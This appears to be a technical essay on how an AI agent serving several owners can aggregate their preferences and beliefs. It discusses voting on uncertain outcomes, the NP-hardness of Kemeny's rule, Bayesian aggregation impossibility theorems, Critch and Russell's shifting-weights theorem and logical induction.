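Endriss's *Voting on Actions with Uncertain Outcomes* shows that the order of the steps can decide the result. The members in his model are uncertain about the state of the world, but the arithmetic is the same if the "state" is the answer to an unfinished calculation. His simplest example has two states, A and B, and two actions, staying in the current state or changing to the other. Three members have the following beliefs and preferences.

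| Member | Thinks the current state is | Wants to end up in | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | stay |
| 2 | A | B | change |
| 3 | B | B | stay |
| Majority | A | B | stay |

If each member works out what to do and the group votes on those actions, it stays, two votes to one. If the members vote separately on the facts and the goal, they conclude that they are in A and want to be in B, so they should change. Endriss says that changing is arguably the better choice. But if member 3 is right about the facts, staying gets the group where the majority wants to be.

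Voting on the goal before settling the facts can also go wrong. In his second example, two members think the state is A or C and rank A, C, B, and three think it is B or C and rank B, A, C. From C, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A or B, both actions lead to C. All five members consider C possible, so the group takes C as the current state. Under the Borda count, with one point for each state ranked below, A gets 7 points, B gets 6 and C gets 2, which favours action a. But neither action can leave the group in C. Without C, B beats A by three votes to two, and the group should take action b. Including the unreachable option C changes the result because the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

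Settling the facts too early is also risky. Suppose nine of ten members think the state is A or C and rank the states A, C, B from best to worst, while the tenth thinks it is A or B and ranks them B, C, A. Action a leads from C to B, action b leads from C to A, and neither has any effect in A or B. A gets ten votes as the current state and C gets nine. If the group settles on A, the two actions look equal and it may pick action a by default. If the state is C, action a leads to B, which nine members like least. Action b avoids that risk and is no worse if the state is A or B.

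Endriss's practical advice is to combine beliefs and preferences separately, keep every state with above-average support, and then compare the actions case by case. This protects against the third problem but not always against the second, and he thinks fully integrating the two steps is better in principle. Comparing case by case requires knowing which result each action produces from each state, not just a list of possible results. Suppose a member prefers A to B and B to C, and every action leaves A and C unchanged, but from B one action leads to A and another to C. Both actions have the same possible results, A and C, but the one that leads from B to A is never worse and sometimes better.

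### When the agent can't compute its own rule

For the preferences, Endriss suggests Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the members' rankings. Each pair that a member ranks in the opposite order counts as one disagreement. For the cycle of three jobs, each owner's own ranking has four disagreements and the other three possible rankings have five, so the three owners' rankings tie.

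Finding the best ranking by trying them all means checking 6 rankings for three options, 3,628,800 for ten and about 2.4 billion billion for twenty. Better algorithms avoid much of this work, but no known algorithm stays fast on every profile as the number of options grows. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case could also be used to quickly solve many other problems with no known fast method, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

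Kemeny's rule is easy to compute for two members, since either member's own ranking is optimal. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, showed that it is already NP-hard for three, which settled a question that had been open for 25 years. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof.

Madarasi (2026) proved the same result independently in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, and showed that it is also hard to decide whether a given option can come first and to check whether a proposed ranking is optimal. An owner who thinks the agent has misapplied the rule can prove it by producing a better ranking, but there may be no comparably short proof that the agent has applied the rule correctly.

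*Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) traces the difficulty to the cyclic part of the majority preferences. Madarasi notes that this part vanishes if more than two thirds of the members agree on the order of every pair. If three such majorities formed a cycle, fewer than a third of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would accept all three. That is impossible, because a member's ranking cannot be circular. With three members, however, the condition requires unanimous agreement on every pair.

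The van agent can therefore know its rule and every owner's ranking and still be uncertain which plan the rule selects. If it has to act before it finishes the search, it will in practice follow some other rule. Endriss and Grandi mention a substitute that takes little computation, which is to always return one of the owners' own rankings. If the agent returns the one with the fewest total disagreements, then with three owners it has at most a third more disagreements than the Kemeny ranking. Let the Kemeny ranking have D disagreements in total, of which d are with the closest owner. That owner's disagreements with each other owner number at most d plus the other owner's disagreements with the Kemeny ranking. Over the two other owners, this adds up to at most 2d + (D − d), or D + d, which is at most 4D/3 because d is at most D/3.

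A good total doesn't guarantee a good first choice. Suppose the owners rank four plans as follows:

- Alice: Q, P, R, S
- Bob: P, R, Q, S
- Carol: P, Q, S, R

The majority preferences contain no cycle and give the order P, Q, R, S, which Kemeny's rule selects with three disagreements. Each owner's ranking has four disagreements. If the agent breaks the tie alphabetically, it follows Alice and chooses Q, although a majority prefers P to each other plan. The substitute still satisfies Pareto and has no dictator, since another profile may favour another owner. But unlike Kemeny's rule, it doesn't always rank first an option that beats all others by a majority, and its tie-break favours Alice. Like Kemeny's rule, it also violates independence.

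The agent can repair the first fault by swapping neighbouring plans whenever this lowers the total disagreement. Here one swap gives P, Q, R, S. Each swap removes at least one disagreement, so with three members and ten options the process ends within 135 swaps. When it ends, every neighbouring pair is in majority order. If the three members' majority preferences have no cycle, the result is the Kemeny ranking. The swaps also preserve Pareto, because reversing a pair on which everyone agrees would raise the total. With a cycle, the result can depend on whose ranking the agent started from, and on long lists it may be worse than Kemeny's.

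A search that runs until the deadline may reach a different ranking from the same profile on a faster computer, so it isn't an aggregation rule unless the designer fixes the number of steps.

### Infinitely many members

Another limit is that no program could compute some rules, however long it ran. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that infinite societies have rules that meet Arrow's other conditions without a dictator. The argument about ever smaller winning coalitions fails for these societies because "everyone from member 1 on", "everyone from member 2 on" and so on can all be winning coalitions, yet no member belongs to all of them.

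Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, proved that any rule satisfying unanimity and independence has a dictator if it is computable in a fairly weak sense. He numbers the members and describes each coalition by a program that decides who belongs to it. A rule counts as computable if, for each pair of options, some algorithm can work out the joint preference from these descriptions.

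The proof uses the rule to test whether programs stop. If the rule has no dictator, no finite coalition wins, and every coalition that lacks only finitely many members wins. Take any program, and put member n in a coalition if the program stops within n steps. If the program stops, the coalition contains everyone from some number on, so it wins. If the program runs forever, the coalition is empty and loses. An algorithm for the joint preference could therefore be used to determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. Mihara (1999) later gave a concrete rule without a dictator, but computing it requires an "oracle" that supplies answers no program can work out.

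This result doesn't restrict finite groups with a finite list of options, because any rule for them is a finite table with one row per profile, and a program can look up the answer. Arrow's theorem already rules out the attractive tables, for reasons unrelated to computing. For three members and nine options, the table would have about 3.6 × 10^20 rows, so the obstacle is time and memory, as with Kemeny's rule.

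Three owners can still form an infinite society in Mihara's sense. Suppose the unfinished calculation could yield any whole number and each owner gives a separate ranking for each answer. Mihara treats every combination of a person and an answer as an individual. A dictator might then be "Alice, if the answer is 17", and the agent would follow her ranking for that case even if the answer were almost certainly something else. Limiting the answers to a finite list still leaves a dictator of this kind, by Arrow's theorem. The agent needs more than rankings, such as the probabilities and comparable utilities in Harsanyi's theorem.

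| Condition | What fails | Available repair |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rankings | Members can't compare plans whose consequences they haven't worked out | Allow gaps, or collect best guesses and update them |
| Unrestricted domain | Profiles may include beliefs in impossible answers, and nobody can exclude these in advance | Use majority voting only where every way of filling the gaps meets Sen's condition |
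| Transitive joint ranking | Filling a gap can create a majority cycle | Use Kemeny's rule, or choose a lottery as Brandl and Brandt propose |
| Pareto | Agreement may vanish when the calculation ends | Require agreement in every case still open |
| Independence | The rule must ignore evidence contained in other comparisons | Combine beliefs separately, and remove unreachable options before voting |
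| No dictator | With the other conditions in place, guaranteeing even one joint comparison requires a dictator | Accept vetoes and blank rankings, or use comparable utilities |
| A rule the agent can compute (implicit in Arrow) | Kemeny's rule can take too long, even with three members | Start from a member's ranking and make a fixed number of improving swaps |

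## Weighting members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's weighted sum depends on everyone using the same probabilities. Suppose the clinics are across a river. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the bridge will stay open all winter, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it won't. They have read the same engineers' reports, talked it over and still disagree. The agent could use Alice's probability, Bob's or one in between. Whatever it does, it will sometimes have to reject a plan that both owners prefer, unless it ignores one of them completely.

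To see why, let q be the agent's probability that the bridge stays open, and suppose the agent can promise Alice an extra clinic visit, which is worth 1 to her and makes no difference to Bob. Alice finds "a visit if the bridge stays open" exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of a visit in a lottery whose odds everyone accepts. Bob is indifferent between them because neither affects him. By the Pareto condition, the agent must be indifferent too, so

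(Alice's weight) × q = (Alice's weight) × 0.9.

An extra school run that matters only to Bob gives the matching equation

(Bob's weight) × q = (Bob's weight) × 0.1.

If both weights were positive, q would have to equal both 0.9 and 0.1. So one weight is zero, and the agent adopts the other owner's beliefs and utilities. The same would happen if the owners' beliefs were 90 and 89 per cent.

### The impossibility results

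Mongin proves the general version of this argument in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. If two members have different probabilities, and their utility functions are neither equivalent nor exact opposites, only a dictatorship satisfies the ordinary Pareto conditions. A stronger condition also requires the joint preference to favour a plan whenever one member strictly prefers it and nobody objects. Even a dictatorship fails this condition, because an agent that ignores Bob is indifferent to a school run that helps him and makes no difference to the other member.

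Economists and statisticians reached this conclusion by several routes. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered rules that derive the group's beliefs only from the members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They showed that if such a rule respects unanimous beliefs and always gives Pareto-optimal decisions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved a theorem for two members in 1989. Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, the working paper for his 1995 article, derived the result from Savage's axioms, which don't require lotteries with agreed odds. He considered one profile at a time, so the result applies even to a single pair of members who disagree, and a designer can't escape it by restricting the domain,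 as she can with Arrow's theorem.

With three or more members there are exceptions. Suppose Alice cares only about clinics, Bob cares only about schools, and both give the bridge a 40 per cent chance. Carol cares about clinics and schools equally and gives it a 60 per cent chance. The sum of their expected utilities is what a single agent would calculate if it gave the bridge a 50 per cent chance and valued clinics and schools equally. No member is a dictator, because none of them gives the bridge a 50 per cent chance. But this works only because Carol's utility is the sum of Alice's and Bob's. Mongin's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that no member's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

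Letting members give ranges instead of exact probabilities does not always resolve their disagreement. Suppose each member prefers one plan to another only if it is better for every probability in their range. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, recounts a 2016 proof by Eric Danan and colleagues that the joint range must then lie inside the range of every member who has a positive weight. If Alice says 60 to 95 per cent and Bob says 30 to 70, the agent can use anything from 60 to 70. If Bob says 5 to 50, the ranges do not overlap, and the agent has to ignore Alice or Bob.

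Nakamura's own theorem is more discouraging. He lets members regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. Each member has a function c, which is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. The member finds plan f at least as good as plan g if, for every probability p,

(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

So f may fall short of g by a small margin under a plausible p and by a large one under an implausible p. Nakamura proves that, at every p, the agent's c must be at least as large as each member's c times that member's weight. The agent's c has to be zero at some p, and the c of every member with a positive weight must be zero there too. Those members therefore need to share a most plausible probability. If Alice finds 50 per cent the most plausible and Bob 51, the agent has to ignore one of them, even if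 each finds the other's figure almost as plausible.

Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second, "dual" Pareto condition. When members have exact probabilities, this condition is roughly equivalent to applying unanimity to strict preferences. When members have ranges of probabilities, the condition makes it impossible to combine their utilities without ignoring some members, even if all the ranges are identical.

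### Adding up expectations anyway

The agent can calculate Alice's expected utility with her probabilities and Bob's with his, then take a weighted sum of the two. If both weights are positive, the sum satisfies every version of the Pareto condition. The impossibility theorems show only that this sum isn't the expected utility of an agent with one set of beliefs and one fixed utility function. With equal weights, the van agent behaves as if it gave the bridge even odds of staying open, but cared nine times as much about Alice as about Bob if it stays open, and nine times as much about Bob as about Alice if it closes.

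Mongin proves that the paradox disappears if utilities may depend on the state of the world in this way, but he doesn't regard this as a solution. A member's choices reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state. If the utilities can vary freely, nobody can tell from Alice's choices whether she thinks the bridge will probably stay open or just cares more about what happens if it does. In his words, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox." When he adds assumptions that determine the probabilities, the impossibility partly returns. With two members, in each state, either the agent's probability equals one of theirs or their utilities in that state are equivalent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) also finds that two members can compromise only under very restrictive conditions, even with state-dependent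 utilities.

Critch and Russell start by requiring only that the agent's policy be Pareto-optimal, with each member judging the policy by their own beliefs. They then ask what such an agent must do as it makes observations.

Each member has a model of the environment, which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe after any sequence of actions, and a utility function over the whole course of events. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. The derivation has three steps:

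1. The agent can choose between policies by a lottery at the start. So if it can achieve two pairs of expected utilities, it can also achieve every pair on the line between them, and the achievable pairs form a convex region. For each Pareto-optimal point on the edge of this region, there are weights for which that point maximises (Alice's weight × her expected utility) + (Bob's weight × his).
2. The weights can be scaled to add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. Imagine a hidden coin that lands "Alice" with a probability equal to her weight. If it does, her model of the world is correct and only her utility counts. If it lands "Bob", the same holds for him. The expected utility of a policy in this imaginary world is exactly the weighted sum from step 1, so a Pareto-optimal policy is an optimal policy for the mixture of the two models.
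3. An optimal agent in the imaginary world uses Bayes's rule to update its belief about the coin. After some observations, the probability of "Alice" is proportional to her starting weight times the probability that her model gave to those observations.

At each point, the agent therefore chooses the action that maximises

(Alice's weight) × (her probability for the observations) × (her expected utility from here on)

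plus the same product for Bob. Both probabilities take the agent's own past actions as given, so these don't count as evidence for either model. If the members have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

The converse of the theorem, that any policy maximising such a sum is Pareto-optimal, can fail when a weight is zero. An agent that gives Bob zero weight may not provide him a benefit even when doing so would leave the other member no worse off. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) avoids this problem with a looser definition, on which a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both members.

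### The cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a robot that has to divide a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

If the robot splits the cake evenly, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, in effect a bet on the colour, to the even split.

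The shifting weights lead to this policy. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200, and giving it to Bob scores 30, so the robot gives it to her. The robot follows the same policy whenever Alice's initial share of the weight is between 2/11 and 9/11, or roughly 18 to 82 per cent. The size of the disagreement matters more than the starting weights. If each were only 60 per cent sure, the bet would give each of them an expected 18, less than the 20 from splitting, and with equal weights the robot would split the cake.

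No robot with fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob 27. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it to Alice scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), whatever its colour.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake or splits it | at most 20 | at least 20 |
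| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake or splits it | at least 20 | at most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

The rows with exact thirds are included because the robot could break a tie by the cake's colour. When r is 1/3, it could split a red cake and give a green one to Bob. Bob would then expect 29, but Alice would expect only 18.

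Critch suggests another reading of the theorem for members that are parts of one agent. The hidden coin determines both how the world works and whose values are correct, though neither member believes the two are connected. A person who combined several outlooks in this way would come to favour one set of values by observing the world. Critch thinks this might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

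### How the weights behave over time

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind that moves around a grid called FrozenLake. Member 1 wants it to reach a goal marked 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Member 2 wants it to reach a goal marked 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

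In the first run, moves always worked. The agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move multiplied member 2's weight by 0.8 and left member 1's unchanged. After eight successes, member 2's weight relative to member 1's had fallen to about 17 per cent of its starting value, and the agent turned and went to goal 1. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Member 1 had considered this impossible, so his weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have raised it.

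Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing member's expected reward from each position in the runs, by simulating the rest of the run 100 times in that member's model and averaging the rewards. They did this because a member who expects nothing more from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. Member 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Member 1 expected nothing more after one step. These two runs on one small grid show that the temptation can arise suddenly, but they can't show how often it would.

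Economists had found the same pattern in how groups share money. In Robert Wilson's 1968 theory of syndicates, a group shares the proceeds of a risky venture. An efficient group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities in each state of the world, multiplying each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the state. If utility is the logarithm of money, the members' shares are proportional to these adjusted weights. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice gives rain a 50 per cent chance each day, Bob gives it 80 per cent, and it rains on ten days out of twenty. Each pair of one wet and one dry day multiplies Alice's weight by 0.25 and Bob's by 0.16, so Bob ends up with about 1 per cent of the money. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 2006 that, in markets where people can trade on every event, equally patient traders with persistently less accurate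 beliefs tend to lose their share in the long run.

The theorem takes the members' beliefs as given and assumes that they know each other's. That is reasonable only if they have already learned what they can from each other. If Bob has inspected the bridge and Alice hasn't, she should change her mind, or give him some of her weight in exchange for the information. Critch lists this among several open problems. Another is that Pareto-optimality is a weak requirement, since a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob also meets it. A bargain has to leave each member better off than they would be without it, and the theorem doesn't determine which weights achieve that.

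A confident member can also gain by pretending to be unsure, because his weight then falls less when his real prediction is wrong. Suppose that in the cake example, with equal starting weights, Bob tells the robot that he has no idea what colour the cake will be. If it is green, the weights become 5 to 1 in his favour and he gets all of it. If it is red, they become only 9 to 5 in Alice's favour, and the robot splits it. Given his real beliefs, Bob now expects 29 instead of 27. Alice expects 18, which is less than she would get from an even split.

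### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Suppose Alice and Bob propose a bet about the bridge. Whoever is right gets to use the other's vans for the season. The winner would gain 10, and the other would lose 20 because they would have to break contracts.

| | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge stays open | +10 | −20 | −10 |
| Bridge closes | −20 | +10 | −10 |
| Each owner's own expectation | +7 | +7 | |

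Each owner expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both want the wager. Yet the total is −10 whether or not the bridge stays open, and the agent can see this without knowing anything about the bridge. Mongin called such cases spurious unanimity, because the owners agree only when their differences in preference and belief cancel out.

An agent with shifting weights accepts the wager. If it still had the choice after the bridge had stayed open, it would go through with the wager even then, because the weights would be 9 to 1 for Alice and her gain of 10 would count for more than Bob's loss of 20. The cake bet has the same defect in a milder form. Whatever the colour, Alice and Bob end up with 30 between them instead of the 40 they could have had.

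Mongin argues that the Pareto condition is plausible only for values. We may owe it to people to accept their goals without criticism, but the agent should judge their factual beliefs by the evidence. He adds that it can be wrong to follow even unanimous beliefs when members have different evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob both start at even odds, and each then gets a separate piece of evidence that favours the bridge by 4 to 1, which brings each of them to 80 per cent. Together the two pieces favour the bridge by 16 to 1, so someone who knows about both should be at 94 per cent. But an agent that respected the owners' unanimous preferences between bets and lotteries would have to stay at 80 per cent.

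He therefore prefers to apply unanimity only to outcomes and to form the agent's beliefs separately, though he has reservations. People's views about outcomes also depend on facts. We dislike a hole in the ozone layer because of what we have learned about it from science, and a large fortune is worth little to someone who knows he will die tomorrow. The agent would also have to know each member's probabilities and utilities, whereas the ordinary Pareto condition requires only their preferences between plans.

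### Restricting unanimity

If the full Pareto condition is too strong, a designer can limit it to cases where the members' agreement doesn't depend on their disagreement about the facts. In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler limited it to plans whose results depend on events to which all members give the same probability. They showed that the joint utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the joint probability a weighted average of their probabilities. Their condition doesn't apply to the wager, because the owners disagree about the bridge. An agent with equal weights and a probability of 50 per cent satisfies the condition and turns the wager down.

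Averaging the owners' probabilities after they update on new evidence can give a different result from updating their average. Suppose an inspector passes the bridge, and the probability of a pass is 0.8 if the bridge is going to stay open and 0.4 if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, Alice goes from 90 to about 95 per cent and Bob from 10 to about 18, so their new average is about 56. But applying Bayes's rule to their old average of 50 gives 67. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, mention a solution by Franz Dietrich, who uses geometric averages. The geometric mean of the owners' odds is 1 to 1 before the inspection and 2 to 1 after it, so the result is 67 per cent whether the agent averages before or after updating.

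The agent can also keep the ordinary average and adjust its weights. Alice gave the inspector's verdict a probability of 0.76 and Bob gave it 0.44. If the agent multiplies their equal weights by these numbers, the new average is 67 per cent, as Bayes's rule requires. This is the same adjustment as in Critch and Russell's theorem, but here it affects only the agent's beliefs. Alice's better prediction gives her more influence over the agent's estimate of whether the bridge will stay open, without increasing her influence over whether clinics matter more than schools.

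Pivato and Tchouante object to using a single theorem to settle both the agent's beliefs and its values. They argue that what to believe is a question about evidence, while how to weigh people's interests is a question of ethics, so the answers needn't come from the same data. Their own Pareto condition applies unanimity only to plans that depend on events about which people almost agree, even when they disagree about everything else. For example, Alice and Bob may have very different expectations about this winter's rainfall, but both will give about a 50 per cent chance to its sixth decimal digit being even. The plans depend on finer and finer details like this one. Pivato and Tchouante prove that the condition holds exactly when the joint utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and that it leaves the agent's beliefs open. The result also covers members who have a set of probabilities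 instead of just one. The proof concerns uncertainty about physical events, not about the results of unfinished calculations.

A weaker condition also helps when members have ranges. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* describes a result by Danan and colleagues in which the joint range need only lie within the span of all the members' ranges. If Alice says 60 to 95 per cent and Bob says 5 to 50, the agent may use any range between 5 and 95, and neither owner has to drop out.

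Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a different test in 2014. Everyone affected must prefer the plan by their own beliefs, and there must also be some single probability that would make all of them prefer it. The wager fails because Alice gains on average only if the bridge has more than a two-thirds chance of staying open, and Bob only if it has less than a one-third chance. The cake bet fails in the same way. But suppose a plan gives each owner 10 if the bridge stays open and costs each of them 1 if it closes. Alice expects 8.9 and Bob 0.1, and at even odds each would expect 4.5, so this plan passes. The 2004 condition doesn't apply to it, because the owners disagree about the bridge. The 2014 test is therefore better at separating wagers from joint ventures, though it only approves certain changes and doesn't rank every plan for the agent.

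Betting is closely connected with the impossibility theorems. Nakamura points to earlier work on markets showing that, if total wealth is certain, people can reach a Pareto-optimal division without betting exactly when they share a most plausible probability. His own theorem requires the same condition if the agent is to give weight to everyone. So a designer who faces the impossibility should also expect the members to want to bet.

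### The case for letting members bet

The totals in the wager assume that a unit of Alice's utility is worth about as much as a unit of Bob's. If her units count for more than twice as much as his, the wager has a positive total when the bridge stays open, and whether to accept it depends on the probabilities. If their utilities aren't comparable, the total of −10 has no meaning, and the owners' agreement is the only remaining basis for deciding.

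Some economists keep the full Pareto condition for other reasons. Pivato and Tchouante give Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont as examples. Both reject combining beliefs and utilities separately, partly because a person's utility may depend on the state of the world. Sprumont builds his rules directly on the members' preferences between plans. The drawback is that the group's decisions no longer fit any single set of beliefs and values.

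Critch's reason is practical, since the members have to agree to the joint agent before it exists. If it will give each of them 20 when a bet would give each an expected 27, they may prefer to build separate agents, which could then compete. He has in mind companies, states and people who share a household robot. This argument depends on the members keeping their word, and the loser in the FrozenLake runs had a strong reason to break it. It also applies only to members who can leave. If the members are parts of one agent, no part can leave to build its own agent. An agent that wagers one of its aims against another ends up with less of what it values.

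How much a bet between Alice and Bob wastes depends on what they stake. Critch and Russell mention two people who bet $100 on the year of Michael Jackson's birth. Such a bet moves money from one person to the other and destroys little, whereas the wager on the bridge breaks contracts and wastes half of what the loser gives up. The owners can bet money without the agent's help, so the agent can keep its weights on their utilities fixed and use their predictions only to form its beliefs about the bridge.

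## Adjusting the weights when a mathematical question is settled

Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights but disagree about whether a calculation will show that some route reaches all forty clinics in a working day. Alice gives this a probability of 0.8, and Bob gives it 0.4. If the agent finishes the calculation, it could treat the result as one more observation and apply Critch and Russell's rule, which multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the agent's observations.

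| Result | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice's new weight | Bob's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route exists | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| No route | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The new weights don't change the choice between the clinics and the schools, but they affect later decisions. Suppose the next choice is between a job worth 5 to Alice and one worth 6 to Bob. With equal weights, the agent would do Bob's job. After a proof that the route exists, Alice's job scores 3.3 and Bob's scores 2, so the agent does hers.

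Each owner has a reason to accept this arrangement in advance. Using her own probabilities, Alice expects her weight to be 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 0.58. Bob, using his, also expects a weight of about 0.58. They can't both be right, since the weights add up to 1. Someone who thought the route 60 per cent likely would expect each weight to be 0.5 on average.

The proof of the shifting-weights theorem also works for a single calculation like this one, because it uses the probabilities that members give to each possible observation, whether the observation comes from a camera or a processor. It requires each member's probabilities for the possible results to add up to 1 and to stay the same until the result arrives. People who are still working on the mathematics rarely meet the second requirement.

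### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Suppose Alice thinks about the road map for an afternoon and lowers her probability from 0.8 to 0.5. The agent then finds a route. Her weight becomes 0.67 if the agent uses her original probability, or 0.56 if it uses the revised one.

This problem wouldn't have arisen if a driver's report had changed her mind. The agent would multiply her weight by the probability she gave to the report, and then by the probability she gave to the route after hearing it. The product is the probability she originally gave to the report and the route together, so adjusting the weights once or twice gives the same result. But she changed her mind by thinking for an afternoon, so there was no report to which she or Bob could have given a probability.

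Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain that a limited reasoner's knowledge includes both the statements it knows and the details of the inferences it has made from them, so a list of observations can't account for every change of belief. For example, the daily price changes of a logical inductor aren't Bayesian updates on any stated piece of evidence.

The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs. If Alice's probability changes every afternoon, Bob's knowledge of it is soon out of date.

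Probabilities of zero are also dangerous, because a logical inductor may assign zero to a true statement on any given day. If Alice took her probabilities from that inductor and the statement was proved that day, she would permanently lose all her weight. If Bob's inductor made the same mistake, both weights would be zero, and the theorem would then allow the agent to do anything, as Critch and Russell note.

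### Turning price changes into observations

Demski and colleagues describe a partial solution from unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat, called Bayesian logical induction. The idea is to treat each day's complete list of prices as the observation. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with a logical inductor whose prices always obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not".
2. On each day, separate the "small" statements, which the market actually prices, from all the rest, which are "large". We can set the probabilities of large statements as we like without making the market exploitable. A statement that spells out the whole price list for some day is large on that day and before, because it is much longer than anything on the list.
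3. Round the prices, so that only finitely many price lists are possible on any day. The rounding must become finer quickly enough to preserve the inductor's guarantees.
4. Set the conditional probabilities. Supposing that tomorrow's price list will be L, the probability of any statement is its price in L. If we suppose particular lists for two future days, the later list determines the probability.
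5. Choose probabilities for tomorrow's possible lists so that, for every statement, today's price equals the average of tomorrow's possible prices.

For example, suppose the route statement costs 60 cents today and its price on tomorrow's list will be either 80 or 40 cents. Equal probabilities for the two lists satisfy the last step for this statement, since the average of 80 and 40 is 60. If the list with 80 cents appears, the reasoner updates by Bayes's rule to 80 cents. The process that publishes theorems must also eventually publish the statement that this was the day's list.

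An afternoon of thought now gives the reasoner an observation, but only of its own prices. To adjust the weights, the agent needs something to which both owners gave a probability, and Bob may not have given one to Alice's prices tomorrow. Both owners could instead predict the prices of a single inductor run by the agent, but they would then gain weight by guessing how that inductor will change its prices, and those changes may be arbitrary early on.

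Eisenstat's conditions also allow a reasoner to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The averages in the last step then balance automatically, but the reasoner has given no chance to any change in price. An owner who reasoned this way would lose all weight the first time a price moved. Demski and colleagues find this solution unsatisfying, partly because the same reasoner's small beliefs probably allow for price changes. They conclude that the proposal leaves out some constraints that a sensible reasoner should meet. They also suggest a version without rounding, which updates on tomorrow's list being very close to a given list.

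### Why limited reasoners disagree

Alice and Bob know that they disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that this can't happen to ideal Bayesian reasoners who would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Cowen and Hanson explain why in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). Take all the situations in which it is common knowledge that Alice says 0.8 and Bob says 0.4. If Alice knew only that she was in one of these situations, she would still say 0.8, because that is her estimate in all of them. Bob would likewise say 0.4. But they would then have the same information and different estimates, which contradicts the assumption.

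*For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (Hanson 2003) extends the argument to people who want to reason this way but make errors because they can't do all the calculations. Each person's estimate is the ideal estimate plus an error. Alice's and Bob's ideal estimates have the same average over the situations in which they knowingly disagree. So if Alice's estimate is always 0.4 above Bob's, her average error must be 0.4 above his. If each believes their own errors average zero, Alice must think Bob's estimates are 0.4 too low on average, and Bob must think hers are 0.4 too high.

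They therefore also disagree about each other's average error. This error is the same in every possible situation, so private information about the world is irrelevant to it. Hanson concludes that such disagreements come from different calculations, or from different starting beliefs if the owners don't share those, and aren't fundamentally about information. He first worked this out in his thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, where two people agree on the dimensions of a gold coin and the price of gold but value the coin differently because they use different approximations to pi.

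The dispute about the route is of this kind from the start, because both owners have the same road distances. Changing the weights after the proof therefore rewards the owner who calculated better or made a lucky guess.

Cowen and Hanson argue that a truth-seeker who doesn't know which way of thinking is most reliable should average over several. By that argument, Alice should move towards Bob's estimate even if he knows nothing that she doesn't. In his thesis, Hanson adds that people who knowingly disagree about a calculation seem to be missing a mutually beneficial deal in which one pays the other and they agree on an estimate in between. Alice and Bob might settle on 0.6 for the route, with one paying the other, and leave their weights alone. Hanson left open whether anyone could formalise or enforce such deals.

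### The same formula in a betting market

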